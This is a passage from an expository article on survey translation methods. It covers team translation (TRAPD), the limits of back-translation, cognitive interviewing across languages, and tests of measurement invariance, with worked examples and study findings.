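Reviewers can also lack cultural knowledge about other regions that share their language. The two original reviewers of the Chinese version came from mainland China and knew that some medical terms differ elsewhere, so they asked the project to bring in reviewers from Hong Kong and Taiwan. As a result, the survey gives two names for chlamydia, one familiar in mainland China and Hong Kong and one used in Taiwan.

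### Roles, briefings and records

A team like this needs time and money, so Mohler and colleagues advise researchers to plan for translation while designing the study. The plan should name the translators, reviewers and adjudicators, and set out their training, pay and deadlines. It may also have to include copyeditors, programmers, subject experts and substitutes for people who fall ill. A coordinator can ask a new translator to hand in the first 10% of the work early. If that portion has serious deficiencies, Mohler and colleagues think it is probably better to find another translator than to give this one more training.

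A translator also needs to know what the survey is for. *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr and Zabal, 2020) provides a briefing template that covers the study's aim, who will answer, whether they will read or hear the questions, and whom the translator can ask about problems. Notes on individual items can also prevent misunderstandings. The Australian researchers explained that a question about a "close friend" meant a platonic friend, and asked for a neutral, non-stigmatising term for "sex worker".

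Behr and Zabal call such material "input documentation". They also want a record of the method, covering who translated and reviewed the questionnaire, what their qualifications were and how they worked. Output documentation consists of the drafts, the final version and comments on difficult choices. The comments can show that an apparent mistake was deliberate. For example, an English questionnaire for palliative care patients explains "vomiting" in brackets as "being sick", but the French version leaves the explanation out because *vomir* is an everyday word.

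Writing comments takes effort, and Behr and Zabal say it should be an explicit part of the translator's assignment, with extra pay. In the Australian project, reviewers were unpaid. Researchers asked them to classify errors using the European Social Survey's categories and to explain their preferences, but only the Chinese reviewers used the categories, and the Khmer and Vietnamese reviewers gave no reasons. Vujcich and colleagues note that the distinctions between some categories are subtle for people without a research background. They suggest that a researcher sit with each reviewer and write down the reasons, as happened for the Karen translation.

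Some large surveys treat these records as evidence about the quality of their data. The International Social Survey Programme regularly publishes a summary of how each country made its translation. The OECD's survey of adult skills, PIAAC, considers the translation process when it evaluates the quality of a country's data. But large surveys rarely publish the drafts and comments themselves.

### Evidence and cost

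Mohler and colleagues say that growing evidence supports team translation, and that the method gives researchers more options and a more balanced critique of them. This is plausible, but more options do not necessarily produce better data. The most direct test would be to have separate groups translate the same questionnaire by different methods, randomly assign respondents to the resulting versions, and compare how well each version measures the construct.

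There has been little research of that kind. Vujcich and colleagues cite a review of translation methods for health questionnaires, which found some evidence that simpler and more elaborate procedures produce similar results, though researchers had tested this only on a very small scale. Their own project had no comparison group. It shows that a team can find serious errors that a lone translator would have left in, but not how many errors remained or whether following TRAPD more closely would have removed them.

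Manuel, Contreras and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Practical Translation Approach for Survey Research Projects*, report similar evidence from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They tried a reduced team procedure on two surveys whose original plans included only a translation. One survey needed Spanish, Korean and two written forms of Chinese, and bilingual interviewers found missing words, poor word choices and mistakes in grammar and formality in a vendor's work. In the other, native Spanish speakers suggested changes to wording and cultural fit, and a later review found minor grammar and spelling errors. The researchers conclude that the reviews improved both translations, but they were judging their own procedure and did not test whether the corrections changed anyone's answers.

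The case for using a team therefore depends mostly on the errors that teams have caught. Mistakes like the Khmer ones would spoil a question, so it is reasonable to have at least one other qualified person check a translation. The caught errors are weaker evidence for choosing the full procedure over a cheaper version.

The sources also disagree about cost. Mohler and colleagues maintain that team translation is no more expensive than other approaches, because any careful project has to pay for some kind of review, and translators who already know the difficulties make that review more efficient. They add that translation is a very small part of a survey's budget. Manuel and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed seven experts, write that TRAPD requires a generous budget, staffing and timeline. The disagreement is partly about what to compare team translation with. It may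 cost little more than one translator followed by a thorough review, but it costs a good deal more than accepting whatever a vendor delivers, which is all some projects have budgeted for.

Behr and Zabal quote one figure for the time team translation takes, though neither source gives its cost in money. The figure comes from the Spanish translation of the 2002 National Survey of Family Growth in the United States. Three translators each did a third of the questionnaire, and the meetings to agree on a final version took 21 hours for 503 pages. That pace, about two and a half minutes a page, was possible only because many questions were almost identical to ones the team had already discussed. Total staff time for such meetings is the number of hours multiplied by the number of people in the room and, in an international survey, by the number of languages.

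Manuel and colleagues compare several cheaper arrangements from the literature and add their own, which they call the adapted committee approach.

| Procedure | Translation | Review and adjudication | Pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAPD | Two or three people each translate everything | A second team reviews; the same team or a third one adjudicates | Required |
| Split translation with a review team | Two or three people each translate a part | A team of at least two | Optional |
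| Single translation with a review team | One person | A team of at least two | Optional |
| Split translation with one reviewer | Two or three people each translate a part | One person | None |
| Adapted committee approach | A professional vendor | At least one reviewer comments, the translator decides, and a reviewer checks the finished questionnaire | None |

The adapted committee approach has neither a pretest nor an independent adjudicator. The original translator decides which criticisms of their own work to accept. In the four-language project, the vendor was reluctant to let the reviewers meet the translator, who then accepted all the reviewers' changes without discussion. Any mistakes in those changes would have gone into the questionnaire.

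Manuel and colleagues therefore advise survey managers to question vendors before hiring them. A suitable vendor will let the researchers brief the translators, share a draft and take part in the review. It also won't rely on back-translation (translating the target version back into the source language) to check quality.

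## Back-translation and the errors it misses

Despite such advice, back-translation is probably the most common way of checking a translated questionnaire. *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (Tyupa, 2011) cites one review in which 38 of 47 nursing studies on translating instruments used it, and another in which 34 of 45 reports on international marketing surveys did. *Back-translation practices in organizational research* (Klotz, Swider and Kwon, 2023) describes it as the dominant procedure in organisational psychology. CultureGuard, a multilingual AI safety dataset, was built using an automated version as a filter.

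### Brislin's procedure

The psychologist Richard Brislin made the method popular with an article published in 1970. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, describes the article in detail, though mainly in order to argue against the method. Brislin recommended seven steps:

1. Write English that is likely to translate well, for example in short, simple sentences.
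2. Find competent translators who know the subject.
3. Have one bilingual person translate the text, and another, who has not seen the original, translate the result back into English.
4. Have several raters compare the versions and mark differences in meaning. If they find any, repeat step 3, changing the English where necessary.
5. When no differences remain, try the translation on people who speak the language, revise it, and ask a bilingual person to criticise it.
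6. Give the instrument to bilingual people, some in English, some in translation and some in a mixture of the two, and check that their answers are similar.
7. Report how well the different checks worked.

In practice, "back-translation" often means only step 3 and a comparison of the two English texts. Coulthard counts four procedures in Brislin's article, so when researchers write only that they followed Brislin (1970), readers can't tell which one they used.

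The comparison appeals to researchers who cannot read the target language. An English-speaking psychologist can't judge a questionnaire in Chamorro, a language of Guam, but she can compare its back-translation with the English original. If the original has "food" where the back-translation has "hunger", Brislin's example of a possible error, she can ask the translators about it. She also doesn't have to rely on the first translator's own assessment of the work.

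### The evidence from Guam

In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, Brislin reports a test of the method at the University of Guam, where 94 bilingual students translated six short essays or translated them back. The students spoke ten languages besides English. Brislin and another rater then compared 90 of the back-translations with the originals. They largely agreed on which back-translations had more errors, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.93 depending on the essay, but only 51% to 64% of the errors they marked were the same.

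In Brislin's study, bilingual raters also compared 20 translations of one essay, half in Chamorro and half in Palauan, directly with the English. Their error counts correlated at 0.58 with the counts from the back-translations. Other bilingual readers answered questions about the content of the translations, and their number of mistakes was unrelated to the number of errors in the back-translations (a correlation of −0.02). The errors in the back-translations did predict how well English speakers answered questions about the back-translations themselves (0.76).

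Brislin suggested that the questions might have been too easy to separate good translations from bad ones, and most readers did make few mistakes. Still, his data provide little evidence that researchers can judge from a back-translation how well people will understand the translation.

He had more success with a longer procedure. He and six translators produced a Chamorro version of a 33-item questionnaire about the tendency to present oneself in a good light. The work took more than 200 hours and included three rounds of translation and back-translation, a trial with ten Chamorro speakers and several changes to the English. Eighty bilingual students then answered in English, in Chamorro or in one of two mixtures of the languages, and the average scores of the four groups all fell between 13.95 and 14.45. This is good evidence for the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how much the back-translation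 contributed. The students also all knew English, so they may have understood English-sounding Chamorro that would confuse people who speak only Chamorro.

### How the comparison misleads

The Australian survey asked about "non-traditional medication", meaning pharmaceuticals. If a second translator had translated the literal Vietnamese version, *thuốc phi truyền thống*, back into English as "non-traditional medicine", a researcher comparing the two English texts would have seen an almost perfect match and approved the translation.

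But *thuốc Tây*, which pretest participants preferred, translates back as "Western medicine". The same researcher would have approved the worse translation but might well have marked this one as an error, since the original does not mention the West. Literal translations tend to do well in this kind of comparison because they keep the structure of the English.

Back-translators can also hide errors by repairing them. Brislin's pretests revealed errors that back-translation had not, and he thought this was probably because some back-translators could make good sense of a faulty text. A poor back-translation can also make a good translation look faulty. One set of Palauan translations had the fewest errors when bilingual raters read it directly, but its back-translation was very poor.

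Other problems disappear because English cannot express them. Many languages have a polite and a familiar form of "you", and both come back as "you". A back-translation may also fail to show that the answer options no longer fit the question grammatically, as cApStAn points out in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*.

### The European Quality of Life Survey

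The European Quality of Life Survey has unusually good records for studying such errors. Eurofound, the European Union agency responsible for it, ran the third edition in 34 countries in 2011 and 2012. GfK EU3C's *3rd European Quality of Life Survey Translation report* describes the procedure in the EU countries. For new and modified questions, two translators per language worked independently, and a national project manager reviewed their work. A separate agency, which could not see the English original, then translated the result back into English. The survey's coordinators compared the two English texts and raised any issues with the project managers, and the teams logged their decisions in a spreadsheet.

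In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Behr had additional people repeat the comparison of the back-translations with the English questionnaire. They did not consistently flag the same problems as the official check. Much the same happened with Brislin's two raters. Whether a survey team finds a problem therefore depends partly on who does the comparing.

She also compared the results of the official back-translation with checks by native speakers who read the translations themselves. The back-translation had uncovered some real problems, but it had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems. Behr considers the missed problems more important. A false alarm leads to a discussion with the translator, whereas a missed problem stays in the questionnaire and affects the answers of everyone who misunderstands it. The native speakers' judgments are not a perfect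 standard, because they too may have missed problems or objected to wording that respondents would have understood, but they did judge the text that respondents would hear.

Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of each outcome from Behr's study:

- *A real problem found.* The English questionnaire mentioned charities and gave "fundraising, campaigning" as examples. The translator had used *Wahlkampf*, the German word for an election campaign. It came back as "election campaigning", which is plainly wrong for a charity.
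- *A problem missed.* "I have felt downhearted and depressed" came back as "I've felt low and depressed". The German word was *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more than a low mood. English uses "depressed" for both.
- *A false alarm.* "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation". The English looks suspicious, but there was nothing wrong with the translation.

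In addition to back-translation, Eurofound had the survey's translations validated in 14 languages, and in the candidate countries the survey agencies held interviews about how respondents understood the questions.

### Two experiments

Few experiments compare translation procedures directly. Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, made four French versions of an English questionnaire, with and without back-translation and with and without an expert committee. Fifteen bilingual people compared the versions with the original and ranked the ones made with a committee best, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.0026).

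The researchers also randomly assigned the versions to 1,168 people with rheumatoid arthritis, 2,368 with chronic kidney failure and 538 with diabetes. All four versions had good statistical properties, and the analyses found no significant differences in how their items worked. The paper's title says that the committee "added value" and back-translation did not, but the researchers conclude more mildly that back-translation has "moderate impact". Bilingual readers judged the text to be better when a committee was used, but neither procedure made a detectable difference in the patients' answers.

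Neither procedure made the French scores fully comparable with the English ones. The French and English versions had the same measurement unit but different zero points. The experiment can't show whether this came from the translation or from differences between the French-speaking and English-speaking patients.

A later experiment by Behr and Braun compared back-translation with team translation. Behr's lecture on translating questionnaires, *Fragebogenübersetzungen in der Sozialforschung* (2023), lists it among the few empirical studies of the method. The experiment began with 29 problems, such as mistranslations and poor wording, in first-draft German translations of questions from the International Social Survey Programme. None of the 29 remained in the team approach's final version, while 22 remained after a simple back-translation procedure.

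Behr and Braun then tested 15 of the items in a web survey, giving some respondents the team's wording and others the wording from the back-translation procedure. Five items produced significantly different answers, and they could clearly attribute only one of these differences to an error that back-translation had left in. So most of the remaining errors they tested did not change the estimates.

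Both experiments suggest that respondents can often answer sensibly despite an awkward or slightly wrong translation. That is reassuring for surveys that relied on back-translation, but both experiments used translations from English into a closely related European language with many experienced translators. They provide little evidence about Karen or Shona, where a term may have no obvious equivalent. Researchers also can't know beforehand which error will change the answers, so it is sensible to prefer the procedure that removes more errors, especially if the cost is similar.

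Coulthard made a smaller comparison, using a questionnaire about physical activity. Two expert translators each drafted a translation, then discussed the drafts together, and another translator translated a preliminary draft back into English. The back-translation revealed no problems that the two experts had not already discussed, and it missed many that they had. Coulthard set out to show that experts do not need back-translation and tested only one questionnaire, but his result is consistent with Behr and Braun's.

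### Objections and a limited defence

In its basic form, back-translation means translating a text, translating the result back into the original language, comparing that version with the original, and correcting the translation. Behr and Hanke object that nobody in this process assesses the translation in its own language, which is the main part of the work in team procedures such as TRAPD. In the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines, Mohler and colleagues say that back-translation, though recommended in the past, is not consistent with the latest translation research.

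The CORE System Trust, which sets requirements for translations of its questionnaires for therapy patients, blames earlier bad translations on too much reliance on back-translation. It says the method can produce a literal version that suits neither the questionnaire's design nor the target culture.

Brislin would have accepted much of this criticism. He agreed with an earlier researcher that back-translation alone was not dependable, and he considered a pretest necessary even when the raters found no errors. Because back-translators sometimes made sense of bad texts, he also proposed that a good translator check the grammar and vocabulary of the target version before back-translation. Researchers who only compare the English texts leave out the safeguards he recommended.

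In health research, back-translation is usually one check among several. The guidelines Tyupa describes have ten steps, including two independent translations, a discussion of the back-translations, a comparison across languages and a trial with patients. *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires* (Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) covers patient-reported outcomes, in which patients describe their own health. It reports a general consensus among the main organisations in that field that reviewing the back-translation is an important step. Consensus is weak evidence that the step works, but Tyupa gives some figures on its results.

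He examined 37 health questionnaires that a company had translated from English into Ukrainian for clinical trials. They contained 1,321 items, counting instructions and answer options. After reading the back-translations, the reviewers queried 43% of the items, and the discussions led to changes in 10% of all items, or about 130. Roughly three out of four queries therefore changed nothing. The changes were not necessarily improvements, and the figures don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed.

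One query concerned the question "Have you felt very restless?" The two back-translators translated the Ukrainian word for "restless" as "anxiety" and "concerned". The reviewer asked for a closer synonym, but the translator insisted that the word was adequate. Comparing the English versions could not settle whether "restless" was about fidgeting or worry. The people who had written the question were best placed to decide that.

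Back-translation can be useful in such discussions, because an owner who reads only English can't follow an argument about two Ukrainian words without some kind of gloss. cApStAn suggests that reviewers use back-translation to document potential problems, and Son (2018), in *Back translation as a documentation tool*, argues that it may still be useful for documentation but not for quality control. In this use, someone who reads the target language has already judged the translation, and the English text helps explain that judgment to others.

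In these discussions, the translators also need to know what the questions are for. Ozolins, Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research*, examined the back-translation of questionnaires for cancer patients in Australia who did not speak English. They found that good wording depended on both translators and researchers understanding each item's purpose, knowing the project's requirements and spotting ambiguities in the English. They recommend including translation experts in the research team at every stage and describing the translation process in protocols and reports. They think another method may be better where researchers can't carry out back-translation properly.

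### Matching words and suitable questions

According to *Hmong and Chinese Qualitative Research Interview Questions* (Lor and Gao, 2020), back-translation assumes that both languages have equivalent words and concepts, that their grammatical forms match, and that people understand the concepts in the same way. Comparing the original English with the back-translation can cast doubt on the first two assumptions. Even a perfect back-translation can't test the third, because the process involves only translators and researchers.

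cApStAn gives the example of a test question that asks how many sides a hexagon has. In some languages the correct word for "hexagon" means "six-sided figure", so the translated question contains its own answer. A competent back-translator would write "hexagon", and the two English texts would be identical. The translation is accurate, but the item no longer tests whether pupils know what a hexagon is.

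The item about watching more television, which made no sense in a part of the Sahel without electricity, would also have back-translated perfectly. A match between the original English and the back-translation is evidence that the source and target versions correspond in wording. To find out whether a question suits the people who will answer it, researchers need evidence from those people.

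## Cognitive interviewing across languages

Researchers can collect that evidence through *cognitive interviewing*. They ask a small number of people from the target population to answer a draft question, then explain how they understood it and arrived at their answer. Cognitive interviewing is one way to do the pretesting step of TRAPD.

A Spanish version of an American survey on smoking shows why the explanations matter. It included the statement "Smoking is physically addictive", translated as *Fumar causa adicción física* ("smoking causes physical addiction"). A back-translation would probably have raised no concerns. But when interviewers asked Latino immigrants about their answers, some said they weren't sure what *adicción* meant. Others thought the body became addicted to the arm movement that brings the cigarette to the mouth. Schoua-Glusberg and Villar (2014) report in *Assessing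 Translated Questions via Cognitive Testing* that the revised version refers to nicotine addiction instead.

These people could answer the question, so their survey data would have shown nothing unusual. Latin Americans with more education usually know the phrase, which may be why nobody had expected a problem. Schoua-Glusberg and Villar want evidence from both bilingual experts and people who speak only Spanish, because people who speak only Spanish cannot judge whether two versions ask the same thing, and experts can only predict how those people will understand the Spanish.

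### Four stages of answering a question

Cognitive interviewing grew out of work in the 1980s that applied cognitive psychology to surveys. The usual model divides answering a question into four stages: comprehension, recall, judgment and response. In *Cognitive Interviewing*, Cibelli Hibben and de Jong list typical *probes*, or follow-up questions, for each stage.

A project that tested health questions in seven countries found problems at every stage. One question covered people's overall physical pain or discomfort during the past week, with answers from "none at all" to "extreme". Two others covered the number of days with pain and how strong it was at those times. The table combines typical probes with examples from *Design and Analysis of Cognitive Interviews for Comparative Multinational Testing* (Miller, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2011).

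| Stage | What the respondent does | Typical probe | Trouble with the pain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Works out what the question means | "What does that term mean to you?" | A Bulgarian respondent took "discomfort" to be how one feels after too much food or drink and no sleep |
| Recall | Retrieves the relevant facts | "How did you remember that?" | A British respondent answered "a little" and only later remembered a terrible headache |
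| Judgment | Combines the facts into an answer | "How sure are you of your answer?" | Two people answered "none" because medicine had relieved their pain, then rated the pain as it was before they took it |
| Response | Fits the answer to the options | "How difficult was it for you to pick a response?" | Two-thirds of respondents chose "moderate" at least once, which suggests rough estimates |

Of the 68 people who answered all three questions, 19 gave inconsistent answers. The designers had wanted an average over the whole week, but 62% of respondents gave the same rating for the week as for the painful times alone, even if they had been in pain for only a day or two. The interviews showed that people reached their ratings in inconsistent ways, but could not show whether anyone's rating was correct, because people could say little about the strength of their pain beyond "it was a lot".

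Instead of probing, an interviewer can ask respondents to *think aloud*, which means saying whatever goes through their minds as they answer. Respondents often practise by counting the windows in their home and describing what they picture. Thinking aloud can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but it is hard work for the respondent. Probes are easier to answer, and most studies combine the two. Interviewers who probe only when someone hesitates will miss people who confidently misunderstand the question, but too much probing can make a sound question look faulty.

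Vujcich and colleagues used a simpler method to pretest the Australian sexual health survey. They asked groups who had filled it in whether there was anything they did not understand, any question they found difficult or any error they had noticed. But respondents can't report misunderstandings they are unaware of, such as thinking that physical addiction is about arm movements.

### A round of interviews

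Before the interviews, researchers write down what each question is supposed to measure, since otherwise they can't tell whether a respondent has misunderstood it. They recruit people who resemble the target population and differ from one another in age, education and other relevant ways. For a translated questionnaire, respondents should preferably be monolingual, since bilingual people, like Brislin's students in Guam, may understand a translation even when it is awkward. Interviewers need native or near-native command of the language and training in cognitive interviewing.

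The protocol contains the questions, the planned probes and an introduction explaining that the researchers are testing the questions, not the person. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong cite general guidance of 5 to 15 interviews per round. Each interview should last about an hour and no more than 90 minutes, so researchers often have to leave out parts of a long questionnaire.

Afterwards, the interviewers use the recordings to summarise how each person answered each question and why. Analysts compare the summaries, give similar interpretations or problems the same code, and check whether a code appears mostly in one group, such as people from one country or people with little schooling. If there are several analysts, they should code some of the same interviews to see how often they agree.

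The team then revises the questions and tests them again, because a revision may fail or cause a new problem. In another Spanish question about smoking, the word *bares* ("bars") made women from Guatemala think of places where men drink alone or with prostitutes. The word was right for Spanish speakers from elsewhere, so the researchers kept it and added *cantinas* and *tabernas*. They would need further interviews to learn whether the longer list changed what the Guatemalan women had in mind.

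### Three causes of trouble

When respondents misunderstand a translated question, the cause may be the translation, the source question or a cultural difference. The team can correct a bad translation in one country, but it has to change a faulty source question for everyone. If the cause is a cultural difference, the team may have to find a question that works everywhere or accept that the same question cannot measure the construct in every country.

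In *Identifying Sources of Error in Cross-national Questionnaires*, Fitzgerald, Widdop and colleagues (2011) sorted problems this way for the European Social Survey. They used 90 interviews from the same project as the pain questions, conducted in six countries, with numbers ranging from 8 in Portugal to 29 in Great Britain. Under their scheme, a badly designed source question always causes problems in the source language too, while a translator's mistake never does. Cultural problems are less likely in the source country because the designers know it better.

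One *translation error* affected a question about how efficiently the income tax authorities do their work. Interviewers had to find out who respondents thought these authorities were. Only one person in Portugal mentioned the income tax authorities, while the others talked about tax authorities in general. The researchers discussed this with their Portuguese colleague and discovered that the translation had left out the word "income". The Portuguese team had lacked the resources for the full team translation procedure.

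A less obvious translation error concerned "the system of public services". The German version used *öffentliche Dienstleistungen*, which translates back as "public services". Yet one highly educated woman answered "don't know", explaining that she could not imagine what this might mean. The German researchers concluded that the term was too formal and rarely used in everyday speech.

One example of a *fault in the source question* is an item that asked respondents how most people would rate the social status of "those aged 15-29". Interviews about how respondents chose their answers showed that people in every country had trouble generalising about the group, and that many thought mainly of its youngest members. One Portuguese respondent objected that these ages "encompass very different people". Better translation would not have helped, so the designers changed the wording to "people in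 their 20s".

The researchers' example of a *cultural difference* is a question about how much tax high and low earners should pay. It was meant to measure opinions, but many people felt they needed to know about the tax system to answer it. Interviewers also asked respondents whether the option they chose matched the system in their own country. People in Spain said everyone paid the same proportion of their earnings, when higher earners actually paid a greater proportion. Swiss respondents had little confidence in their answers. The Swiss researchers explained that only the head of a household fills in the tax return there, so other members may know little about taxes. The final version of the question begins "Think of two people, one earning twice as much as the other" and spells out what each option would mean for them.

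This example is less clear-cut than the other two. People in all the countries had some difficulty, so the source question was also at fault. Schoua-Glusberg and Villar add that the Swiss French translation had extra words in the second option, which made it too similar to the first. The translation may have caused some of the Swiss respondents' uncertainty. One question can have all three problems, and fixing one does not remove the others.

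Some source wording works well enough in English but is hard to translate. For a question about whether people see the young as "moral", the German team chose *anständig* ("respectable"). Unlike respondents elsewhere, German respondents did not mention knowing right from wrong. Fitzgerald and colleagues count this as a translation problem caused by the source question. The designers changed the English to "having high moral standards" and added a note for translators.

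Schoua-Glusberg and Villar suggest, based on published reports, that faults in the source may be more common than translation errors or cultural problems. In one American survey, several Spanish speakers asked interviewers to reread a long question about how much the people planning for possible terrorist attacks knew about residents' concerns. The English question was just as overloaded, but nobody had tested it. Such findings are most useful while the source can still be changed, which is also the reason for advance translation.

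### Children's disabilities in six countries

The Washington Group and UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, used repeated rounds of interviews to develop survey questions that identify children with disabilities. *The Development and Testing of a Module on Child Functioning* (Massey, 2018) reports 385 interviews with parents and guardians of children with and without disabilities, far more than most such studies include.

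The first round had 217 interviews in the United States, India, Oman, Belize and Montenegro. Two rounds followed in the United States, with 25 and 16 interviews, and the final round had 127 interviews in India and Jamaica. Native speakers conducted the interviews in English, Hindi, Arabic and Montenegrin. They asked all the questions first and then went back over them with open probes such as "Why did you answer the way that you did?"

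The team revised or dropped almost every question. Parents whose children wore glasses often overlooked the words "when wearing his/her glasses" at the end of the question about seeing, so the team moved them to the beginning. When answering the question about hearing, many parents considered whether their children paid attention. One American said of her son, "I know he can hear, but he doesn't listen." The team changed the question to be about difficulty hearing sounds such as voices or music, and parents in the final round mostly answered about hearing itself. An Indian parent couldn't answer a question about worry and sadness because her son worried a lot but was rarely sad, so the team split it in two.

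Some differences came from where people lived. In Oman, people rarely walk anywhere because of the heat and the availability of cars, and this influenced how parents answered the questions about walking. Parents also had trouble with distances. Americans' estimates of 500 yards ranged from one city block to several miles. The revised questions compare the distance with football fields or a local example.

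The later rounds make this stronger evidence than a single round would be, but they did not cover every language. The team did not test the revised questions with parents in Oman or Montenegro, so the interviews cannot show whether a local example solved the problem with walking in Oman. English accounted for 63% of all interviews. The team also added a question about picking up small objects but did not test it in interviews.

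Some problems remained after the revisions. Parents of disabled children did not always know whether to compare their child with other disabled children. Parents of children without difficulties sometimes answered "some difficulty" because they felt that everyone has some.

The Washington Group argues that cognitive testing can provide the best available evidence that its questions are valid and reliable, because disability has no gold standard to check them against. The interviews are good evidence of how parents understood the questions, but weaker evidence that the answers identify the right children, since that also depends on how accurately parents judge their child's abilities.

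### Web probing

*Web probing* puts the probes into an online survey. After answering a question, respondents see a text box with a probe such as "What did this term mean to you?" Researchers can then estimate how common a misunderstanding is.

The International Social Survey Programme asks how proud people are of their country's social security system. The Mexican version used *sistema de seguridad social*, a close translation. Repke (2024), in *Questionnaire Design for Cross-Cultural Surveys*, reports that 39% of the Mexican respondents to a web probe were thinking of the security situation in Mexico. An analyst comparing Mexican and German answers would partly be comparing views on public safety with views on the welfare state.

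According to Repke, meaningful results require around 100 to 120 answers per country or language. With 110 answers from a random sample, an estimate of 39% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a misunderstanding is common, but not to rank countries that differ only slightly.

When researchers put probes in a web survey, they don't need to train interviewers or transcribe recordings, and every respondent gets the same probes. But nobody can follow up on a vague answer, and more people leave the box empty or write something unusable. Researchers also have to translate the answers, and they cannot reach people who are offline or find writing difficult. One solution is to combine web probing with interviews. A team at the US National Center for Health Statistics used interviews to find the ways people understood its questions, then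 offered those interpretations as answer options in a web survey.

### Limits of the interviews

The probes may need adapting too. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe a study in which interviewers asked whether the words in a letter sounded right or appropriate in the respondent's language or culture. This worked well with Spanish and Russian speakers but less well with Chinese and Korean speakers. Another researcher found that people from different cultures give more useful replies when asked about their answer than when asked to evaluate the question. In Saudi Arabia, indirect probes revealed that a topic was sensitive more often than direct probes did. Indirect probes typically concern how other people would react.

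Schooling or the interviewers' experience may explain some of these difficulties better than culture does. Schoua-Glusberg and Villar point out that English speakers with little education also struggle with parts of the procedure, and that some interviewers working in other languages had less practice. They suggest spending more time explaining the task and giving examples. Massey attributes her project's usable interviews across languages to rigorous training, local interviewers and open-ended probes.

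A central team also has difficulty checking interviews in languages it does not know. The coordinators of the European Social Survey interviews spoke none of the other five languages fluently, so they relied on English summaries and a joint meeting with the national researchers. In a study of refugees and asylum seekers, researchers worked through video interpreters, who tended to dominate the conversation and passed on summaries instead of the respondents' own accounts.

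Analysts can disagree about what counts as a problem even when they share a language. Blair and Conrad (2009), in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, treat finding problems as a measurement that can contain errors. They studied interviewers who assessed their own interviews and independent judges who listened to all of them. Fitzgerald and colleagues sometimes needed several attempts to classify a problem. For example, British respondents understood a question about public services and work-life balance more broadly than people elsewhere. At first the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of the translation or because countries provide different support.

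Small samples are probably the most serious limit. If one person in ten misunderstands a question, a random sample of ten people will include nobody who misunderstands it about 35% of the time, and a sample of fifteen about 21% of the time. Cognitive interviews do not use random samples, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that a round of interviews that finds no problems is weak evidence that a question is sound. Finding a misunderstanding does not show how much it changes a country's average. For that, researchers need many more answers and statistical checks of whether the versions are comparable.

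## Testing whether a scale measures the same thing in each group

Once a few hundred people in each group have answered the same questions, researchers can test statistically whether the groups' scores are comparable. The usual method is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which the statistician Karl Jöreskog introduced in 1971. The method needs a scale, meaning several items that measure one construct. It tests for *measurement invariance*, the property that the scale relates to its construct in the same way in every group.

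### The model

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, explain the method with three statements about immigrants: that the country should welcome them, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. People rate their agreement on a seven-point scale. Those who favour immigration will tend to agree with all three statements, so the answers correlate. Factor analysis attributes the correlation to an unobserved variable, called a *factor*, which represents the construct. Here the construct is a person's attitude to immigration. The model describes each answer as

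answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

The *intercept* is the expected answer of someone whose attitude is at the zero point, which researchers often set at the average of one group. The *loading* is how much the expected answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The *error* covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

In a multi-group analysis, each group can have its own intercepts, loadings and error sizes. Within a group the errors average out to zero, so

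average answer = intercept + loading × average of the construct

Two countries can have different average answers to an item because people's attitudes differ, or because the item has a different intercept or loading in each country. Researchers want to measure only the difference in attitudes.

### One shifted intercept

Suppose the scale has a fourth statement, that immigrants should be free to bring their families, and people in two countries have the same average attitude, zero. In both countries, all loadings are 1 and all intercepts are 4, with one exception. The translator in the second country chose a milder phrase for the statement about families, so people there agree with it more readily and its intercept is 4.4.

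| | Welcome | Support | Encourage | Families | Scale mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second country | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Second country if attitudes really were 0.1 higher | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The scale mean is the average of the four items, so the shift of 0.4 in one item raises it by 0.1. A researcher who looks only at the scale means will report that people in the second country are more favourable to immigration, although attitudes in the two countries are the same. A larger sample makes this false difference more likely to be statistically significant. With 1,500 people per country and a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.7 standard errors, which is significant.

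The averages of the separate items reveal the problem. A real difference in attitudes would raise all four items, as in the last row, but here only one has risen. If a researcher forces the intercepts to be equal in both countries, the model can account for the gap only as a difference in attitudes. With a difference of 0.1, it predicts 4.1 for every item in the second country, and the test detects that this is too high for three items and too low for the fourth.

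The test would fail in this example if the translator had made all four statements slightly milder, so that each intercept rose by 0.1. The item averages would then be identical to those in the last row, and nobody could tell from these answers whether the people or the translation had changed.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers fit the model several times, each time forcing more of it to be the same in every group, and check how much worse it fits. They usually test three levels, which correspond roughly to construct, measurement unit and scalar equivalence:

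- *Configural invariance*: the same items belong to the same factors in every group, but loadings and intercepts can differ. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this does not yet permit any comparison of scores.
- *Metric invariance*: the loadings are also equal. Researchers can compare how the construct relates to other variables, for example whether attitudes to immigration change more with age in one country than in another.
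- *Scalar invariance*: the intercepts are equal too. Researchers can compare the groups' averages on the construct.

Comparing relationships across groups requires equal loadings. Suppose, varying the example, that in both countries young people are one unit more favourable to immigration than old people, but the statement about families has a loading of only 0.5 in the second country. The gap between young and old on the four-item scale is then 1 in the first country and 0.875 in the second, so age appears to matter less there, although it matters equally in both.

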